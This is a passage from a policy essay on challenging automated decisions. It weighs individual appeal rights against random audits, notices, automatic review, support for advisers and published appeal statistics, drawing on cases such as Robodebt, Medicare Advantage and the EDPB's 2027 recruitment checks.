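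Challenging a decision can also help other people. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out that a challenge to one decision can uncover errors throughout a system and save money in the long run. But somebody has to act on the errors. The Australian government, for example, ignored the tribunal rulings against Robodebt.

Much depends on how the law words the right. Kaminski and Urban ask whether the law sets detailed rules or only a broad standard, and whether it guarantees just a procedure or also a particular result. The GDPR mostly sets a standard, because it says that people can contest certain automated decisions but not how a company must handle the challenge. The US Fair Credit Billing Act, another of their case studies, sets out the process in far more detail, so cardholders don't have to rely on the card issuer to design a fair one. A cardholder who reports a billing error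 in writing within 60 days can withhold the disputed amount. The card issuer then has two billing cycles, and at most 90 days, to resolve the dispute, and can't report the amount as overdue in the meantime.

### The argument against relying on rights

*Enslaving the Algorithm* (Edwards and Veale, 2018) warns of a "transparency fallacy". A right to an explanation can look like a remedy without really helping people, because most lack the time, money and expertise to use what they learn.

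*The Limitations of Privacy Rights* (Solove, 2023) extends this criticism to privacy rights in general. People deal with too many organisations to check what each one does with their data, and they can't predict what an organisation will later infer from it. A model's decision about one person also depends on data about everyone else, so people can't control it by managing their own data. For example, Americans can correct errors in their credit files, but they have no say in the formula that turns those files into scores. Solove adds that when few people use their rights, it is easy to blame them for not caring.

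Solove also thinks that laws like Article 22 have the wrong target. Many decisions are troubling because they rely on predictions of a person's behaviour from data about them, and those predictions can be just as unfair when a human makes the final decision. A law aimed at such predictions would cover a loan officer who usually follows the score, but Article 22 probably doesn't.

Some of Solove's objections apply less to appeals than to other privacy rights. Nobody can review the privacy settings of hundreds of companies, but a refused operation is a single event that the patient has a strong reason to contest. About half of the Americans who remembered such a refusal challenged it. But his point about the scoring formula applies fully, because an appeal usually leaves the formula unchanged.

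These scholars all want to combine individual rights with system-wide regulation. Kaminski and Urban want a right to contest "in addition" to such regulation, Solove gives rights a supporting role, and Edwards and Veale say rights deserve "a firm place in the toolbox". Part of the apparent disagreement comes from the laws they discuss. American proposals for AI have relied mainly on system-wide measures such as audits, so Kaminski and Urban stress the rights individuals lack. Edwards and Veale started from European data protection law, which already gives individuals many rights. The remaining dispute is about priorities, such as whether a regulator should spend its next million on handling appeals or on inspecting systems.

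### Fire alarms and police patrols

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) studied a similar choice in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, which examined why the US Congress seemed to neglect its duty to supervise government agencies. They distinguished two kinds of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups object when an agency breaks the rules, and steps in when they object.

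McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress had good reasons to prefer "fire alarm" oversight, which relies on complaints, and had not neglected its duty to oversee agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators check a sample of agencies' work, so they spend time on agencies that are doing nothing wrong and miss violations outside the sample. Fire alarms let them concentrate on problems that bother somebody, while citizens and interest groups do much of the work of finding those problems.

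The burden of complaining is the main difficulty with automated decisions. Industries that object to a regulation have lawyers and lobbyists to challenge it, but most people who lose a benefit don't. A job applicant whom a program filters out may not even know there is anything to report. Contestability rights depend on the affected person to complain, while a random audit can find errors that nobody has reported.

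### An illustration with 100,000 refusals

The following invented figures compare the two kinds of oversight. Suppose a program refuses 100,000 applications in a year, 10,000 of them wrongly. If 2% of the wrongly refused applicants appeal and 80% of them win, appeals correct 160 decisions. If help from advisers raises the appeal rate to 10%, appeals correct 800.

Now suppose an auditor draws 1,000 of the refusals at random and checks them. About 100 will be wrong. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate is

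10% ± 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 1,000),

or about 8% to 12%. Correcting only the wrong files in the sample would help fewer people than the unassisted appeals. But suppose about 50 of those files went wrong for the same reason, such as a program that misreads one type of payslip. The organisation could then search all 100,000 refusals for the same fault and correct 5,000 decisions.

| Measure | Wrong refusals corrected | Wrong refusals that still stand |
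|---|---|---|
| 2% of wrongly refused applicants appeal | 160 | 9,840 |
| 10% appeal, with help | 800 | 9,200 |
| Auditor's sample only | about 100 | about 9,900 |
| Repair of a fault behind half the errors | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| The same repair, and 10% of the others appeal with help | 5,400 | 4,600 |

The figure of 5,000 corrected decisions depends on generous assumptions. The auditor must recognise every wrong decision, one fault must cause half of them, and the organisation must reopen old cases as well as fix the program for future applicants, without introducing new mistakes. If the fault caused only 5% of the errors, repairing it would correct 500 decisions, fewer than the assisted appeals would. The example also assumes that help with appeals doesn't lower their success rate and that people are equally likely to appeal whatever went wrong in their case.

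The table also leaves out appeals from the 90,000 people whom the program rightly refused. If 10% of them appealed too, reviewers would have to go through 10,000 appeals to find the 1,000 good ones. Advisers who turn away hopeless cases would reduce the number of appeals, and AI-written appeals could increase it.

Appeals have an advantage over audits when a fault is rare, because an auditor checks only a sample of cases, while anyone affected can appeal. Suppose a programming mistake affects only 50 of the 100,000 applicants. There is a 61% chance that the auditor's sample contains none of them. But if each of the 50 has a 10% chance of appealing, at least one almost certainly will. Even if each has only a 2% chance, the chance of at least one appeal is 64%. However, one appeal reveals a fault only if the reviewer asks what caused the mistake and whether it happened to others.

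### Notices

The cheapest improvement is to tell people that software made or influenced a decision, why it went against them and how to object. *Spain forces employers to tell staff about workplace algorithms* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a new decree places a duty of this kind on employers and gives them 30 working days to answer requests from existing workers.

Connecticut's front-page notices about its free help service suggest that prominence matters. But a notice can satisfy the law without informing anyone. Solove's example is the cookie notices that websites added after the GDPR took effect. Many people click "accept" just to get to the page, and the website treats the click as consent.

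Kerry Thornhill's comment on Colorado's draft rules suggests how to make notices more useful. Thornhill asks for specific reasons and separates the factors that produced the software's output from the organisation's reasons for acting on it, as Contestability explains. A hiring program might give an applicant a low score because of a gap in her employment, and the employer might reject everyone who scores below a cutoff. The applicant could explain the gap or argue that the cutoff makes no sense for this job, but a notice that mentions only the score would not help her do either.

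Giving specific reasons costs an organisation more than sending a standard letter, because it has to record why it acted in each case. And the reasons help only people who read the letter and have the energy to respond.

### Review that starts automatically

A review that starts automatically, without anyone having to request it, avoids this problem. The best-documented example is in Medicare Advantage, where refusals that insurers uphold on appeal automatically go to independent review. Medicaid managed care and marketplace plans have no such step, and their insurers reverse a smaller share of appealed refusals.

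Automatic review may explain part of that difference, but reversal rates also vary a lot between insurers within each programme. KFF found that UnitedHealth Group reversed 81% of appealed refusals in its Medicaid plans, which have no automatic external review, while Kaiser reversed only 40% in Medicare Advantage, which has it. An insurer can therefore have a high reversal rate without automatic review. This comparison doesn't rule out an effect from automatic review, because the two companies may refuse different kinds of care.

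Medicare's automatic step also comes late, because patients or their doctors still have to make the first appeal. In 2024, insurers fully upheld about 90,000 appealed refusals. If only those cases went to the independent reviewer, automatic review covered about 2% of all refusals.

Reviewing every refusal would reach everyone, but it would be expensive. If each review took an hour, the 100,000 refusals in the illustration would occupy about 60 full-time reviewers for a year. With less time per file, reviewers could easily end up signing off on refusals without properly examining them.

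One compromise is to look harder at doubtful cases before refusing anyone. Naveena Karusala, who led the research near Chennai and Boston, suggests in an article by Harvard's engineering school (SEAS) that software should detect when an applicant is borderline. If a background check leaves a housing applicant between approval and refusal, for instance, the system could ask for more information or pass the case to a human. The applicant wouldn't have to appeal, and staff would read far fewer files.

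But the software would miss mistakes that it makes with confidence. If it has confused the applicant with someone who has a criminal record, her case may seem far from borderline.

### Pausing the decision during a review

An appeal that succeeds after eight months may come too late for someone who has lost their income in the meantime. Thornhill therefore asks Colorado to protect people from avoidable harm while a review is pending.

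The Dutch childcare case shows how much damage a decision can do when it takes effect immediately. If the benefits had continued during the review, the parents could have kept paying for childcare, and the tax authority couldn't have used missed payments against them.

Pausing a decision while someone challenges it works best when the organisation wants to take away something the person already has, such as a benefit or a driver's account. Pausing the refusal of a loan or job is much harder, because the organisation would have to provide what it had just refused. A shorter deadline for answering the challenge would help these applicants more.

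Pausing a decision during an appeal also gives people a reason to appeal just to gain time, especially if an AI tool can write the appeal in minutes. A benefits agency that keeps paying during these appeals may try to recover the money later, which would leave poor claimants in debt. Some decisions also shouldn't wait, such as suspending a ride-hailing driver when the company has good evidence that the driver attacked a passenger. It would make sense to pause decisions that threaten someone's basic income or care, set a short deadline for the review, and require a specific reason for any exception.

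### Who should carry out the review?

In a conjoint experiment reported in *What's the Appeal?*, Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues (2022) asked participants to choose between ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision. The options differed in who carried out the review, whether the person affected could take part, and how long it took, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature mattered. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. They also considered human review with participation the fairest.

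These preferences don't show which kind of review is most accurate. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* cites a large body of research, going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 work, which finds that adding human review to even a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. A person who overrules a good model on a hunch will often be wrong.

But an appeal may give the reviewer information the model didn't have. If a claimant sends in a payslip that the software didn't have, even an average reviewer can improve on its decision. This is a reason to have reviewers concentrate on the person's objection and any new evidence rather than redo the model's prediction. It is also a reason to let people take part in the review, whether or not they find that fairer.

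A second algorithm would review challenges faster, but Lyons and colleagues ask whether it would just repeat the original decision. An algorithm could still help with parts of the review, such as checking whether a corrected income changes the result.

Reviewers also need the power to change the decision. Thornhill asks for this power and for records, made during the review, of what the reviewer considered. Such records would show a court or regulator if a reviewer had closed 300 cases in a day and opened only the summary page of each. Keeping them takes some staff time, though software can log part of the information. Reviewers can also come to fill them in as a formality, so somebody has to read a sample. Thornhill presents some of these safeguards as additions to what Colorado's law now requires.

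### Money, standing and data for intermediaries

Advisers can raise the number of good appeals, but only if somebody pays them and gives them the information they need. Karusala's team recommends that public agencies involve intermediaries in designing their software and explain to those intermediaries how it makes decisions. The system could also put applicants in touch with an adviser before they look for one. Krzysztof Gajos, a computer scientist on the team, suggests that algorithms could identify people who are unlikely to apply on their own and may need encouragement.

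Referrals cost little, but legal advice is expensive. Many legal aid offices already have no room for new clients, and referring people to them would achieve nothing. An agency that pays for advice may be tempted to cut the budget of an office that keeps winning against it, so the money should come from an independent fund or a fixed levy.

Standing, the legal right to bring a case, matters when no individual is willing or able to sue. A union or charity with its own standing can challenge a system before a client comes forward. But it may pursue a case that serves its campaign better than it serves the people affected.

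Access to data is often the bigger obstacle. A school district in Houston used a statistical model of pupils' progress to judge its teachers, and in some cases to end their contracts. The company behind the model wouldn't release its source code or method, which it considered trade secrets. Lyons and colleagues describe how twelve teachers and their union argued successfully in court that this meant they couldn't meaningfully challenge the decisions. The teachers could rely on their constitutional rights because their employer was a public body, but someone refused a job by a private company usually can't make that argument.

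Solove points out that when a decision about one person depends on data about many others, nobody can fully explain it without revealing the other people's information. An accredited research body or union expert could examine the pooled data under a duty of confidentiality and publish only the results. That duty must still allow the expert to report faults, which one of the software agreements offered to American defence experts threatened to prevent.

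### Correcting similar cases after one reversal

If an appeal shows that a program misread one person's payslip, the organisation could be required to look for everyone else with the same kind of payslip and correct any wrong decisions about them. This would help people who never appeal more than most other changes would.

Finding other cases affected by the same error is often technically feasible. After the 2022 Medicare Advantage audit exposed an insurer's programming mistake, the insurer was able to search its records for other bills with the same problem. By contrast, the Dutch tax authority promised apologies only to the parents who had objected, although the others had lost their benefits in the same operation.

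The duty would also change how organisations respond to appeals. The Australian government could quietly accept losing individual Robodebt cases. If one loss had required it to reconsider every debt based on averaging, well over A$1 billion would have been at stake. The government would then have had a strong reason to appeal the tribunal's rulings, and an appeal would have made the dispute public.

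However, an organisation could also avoid the duty by conceding a case before anyone ruled against it. The duty would therefore have to cover conceded cases too. That might discourage goodwill payments in doubtful cases, so the duty could apply only after several reversals for the same reason.

As with collective claims, it can be difficult to decide which cases are similar. The organisation will prefer a narrow definition, as it did in the Dutch case, so an outside body should be able to widen it.

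### Publishing appeal figures

An organisation that already handles appeals can easily count them. The figures are most useful if they cover decisions, appeals and reversals, with separate totals for each type of decision and for decisions that software made alone.

The new American rules on prior authorisation show how easily such a duty can fall short. Besides the missing counts, the rules set no compulsory format, and KFF couldn't find the marketplace figures of CVS, a large insurer. In July 2026 the federal agency in charge had to specify that figures don't count as public if people can't reach them by navigating the insurer's website normally. The rule proposed in 2026 would also standardise definitions and make insurers report how many requests they still refuse after an appeal. But it would not require separate figures for each kind of care, so a plan could refuse most requests for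 nursing care and still report a low overall refusal rate because it approved thousands of scans.

Massachusetts shows what a regulator can do with better figures. In 2025 it required private-market insurers to submit detailed data, including counts, for each category of service. After analysing the data, the state banned prior authorisation for many kinds of in-network care. The ban covers some services, such as physical therapy and scans for cancer patients, for which insurers had received many requests and approved most. Patients no longer have to get permission for this care or appeal a refusal.

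Published figures also create some bad incentives. An insurer can lower its overturn rate by making better decisions or by rejecting more appeals, and it can lower its appeal rate by hiding the appeal form. A regulator therefore also needs to check some of the refusals that nobody appealed.

### Random audits and the 2027 recruitment checks

Lyons and colleagues point out that appeals may not reveal a fault built into an algorithm, such as bias against a group, and that an audit may be better at finding it. An audit can compare how often the system refuses people from different groups, which no individual appellant can do. It can also examine approvals, which nobody has a reason to appeal.

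An audit mainly requires access to files and time from experts, such as the doctors in the 2022 Medicare Advantage audit. That is a small expense for a large insurer or a national regulator but not for a small employer, so audits should probably focus on systems that decide about many people or do serious harm when they are wrong.

It can also be hard to establish what the right decision was. An auditor can compare a benefits decision with the law and a patient's records. But a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, and an employer doesn't see how the candidates it rejected would have done the job. Solove cites the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who observes that organisations often collect no data on the people their algorithms get wrong. In such cases, an auditor could have several experts assess a sample of applications without seeing the program's scores.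 Alternatively, a lender could approve a small random group of applicants just below its cutoff and see who repays, though this would cost the lender money and leave some borrowers with debts they couldn't repay.

European regulators are about to carry out a large police patrol of their own. On 11 November 2026 the EDPB, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, announced that its coordinated enforcement action for 2027 would cover automated decisions in recruitment, including those made with AI. The authorities will focus on tools that screen candidates, and will enforce the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and the related right of access.

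Under the EDPB's *Coordinated Enforcement Framework*, national authorities choose a topic each year and investigate it with a common method. They looked at the right of access in 2024 and the right to erasure in 2025. Each authority decides whether to join, so candidates in some countries may see no checks.

Recruitment is a good area for the authorities to investigate because rejected candidates are poorly placed to complain. The authorities can ask employers directly which tools they use and whether anyone reads the applications that the tools reject.

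However, the announced topic is whether employers respect these rights, and an employer can respect them and still reject good candidates. To find out whether that is happening, an authority would need recruiters to reread a random sample of the rejected applications.
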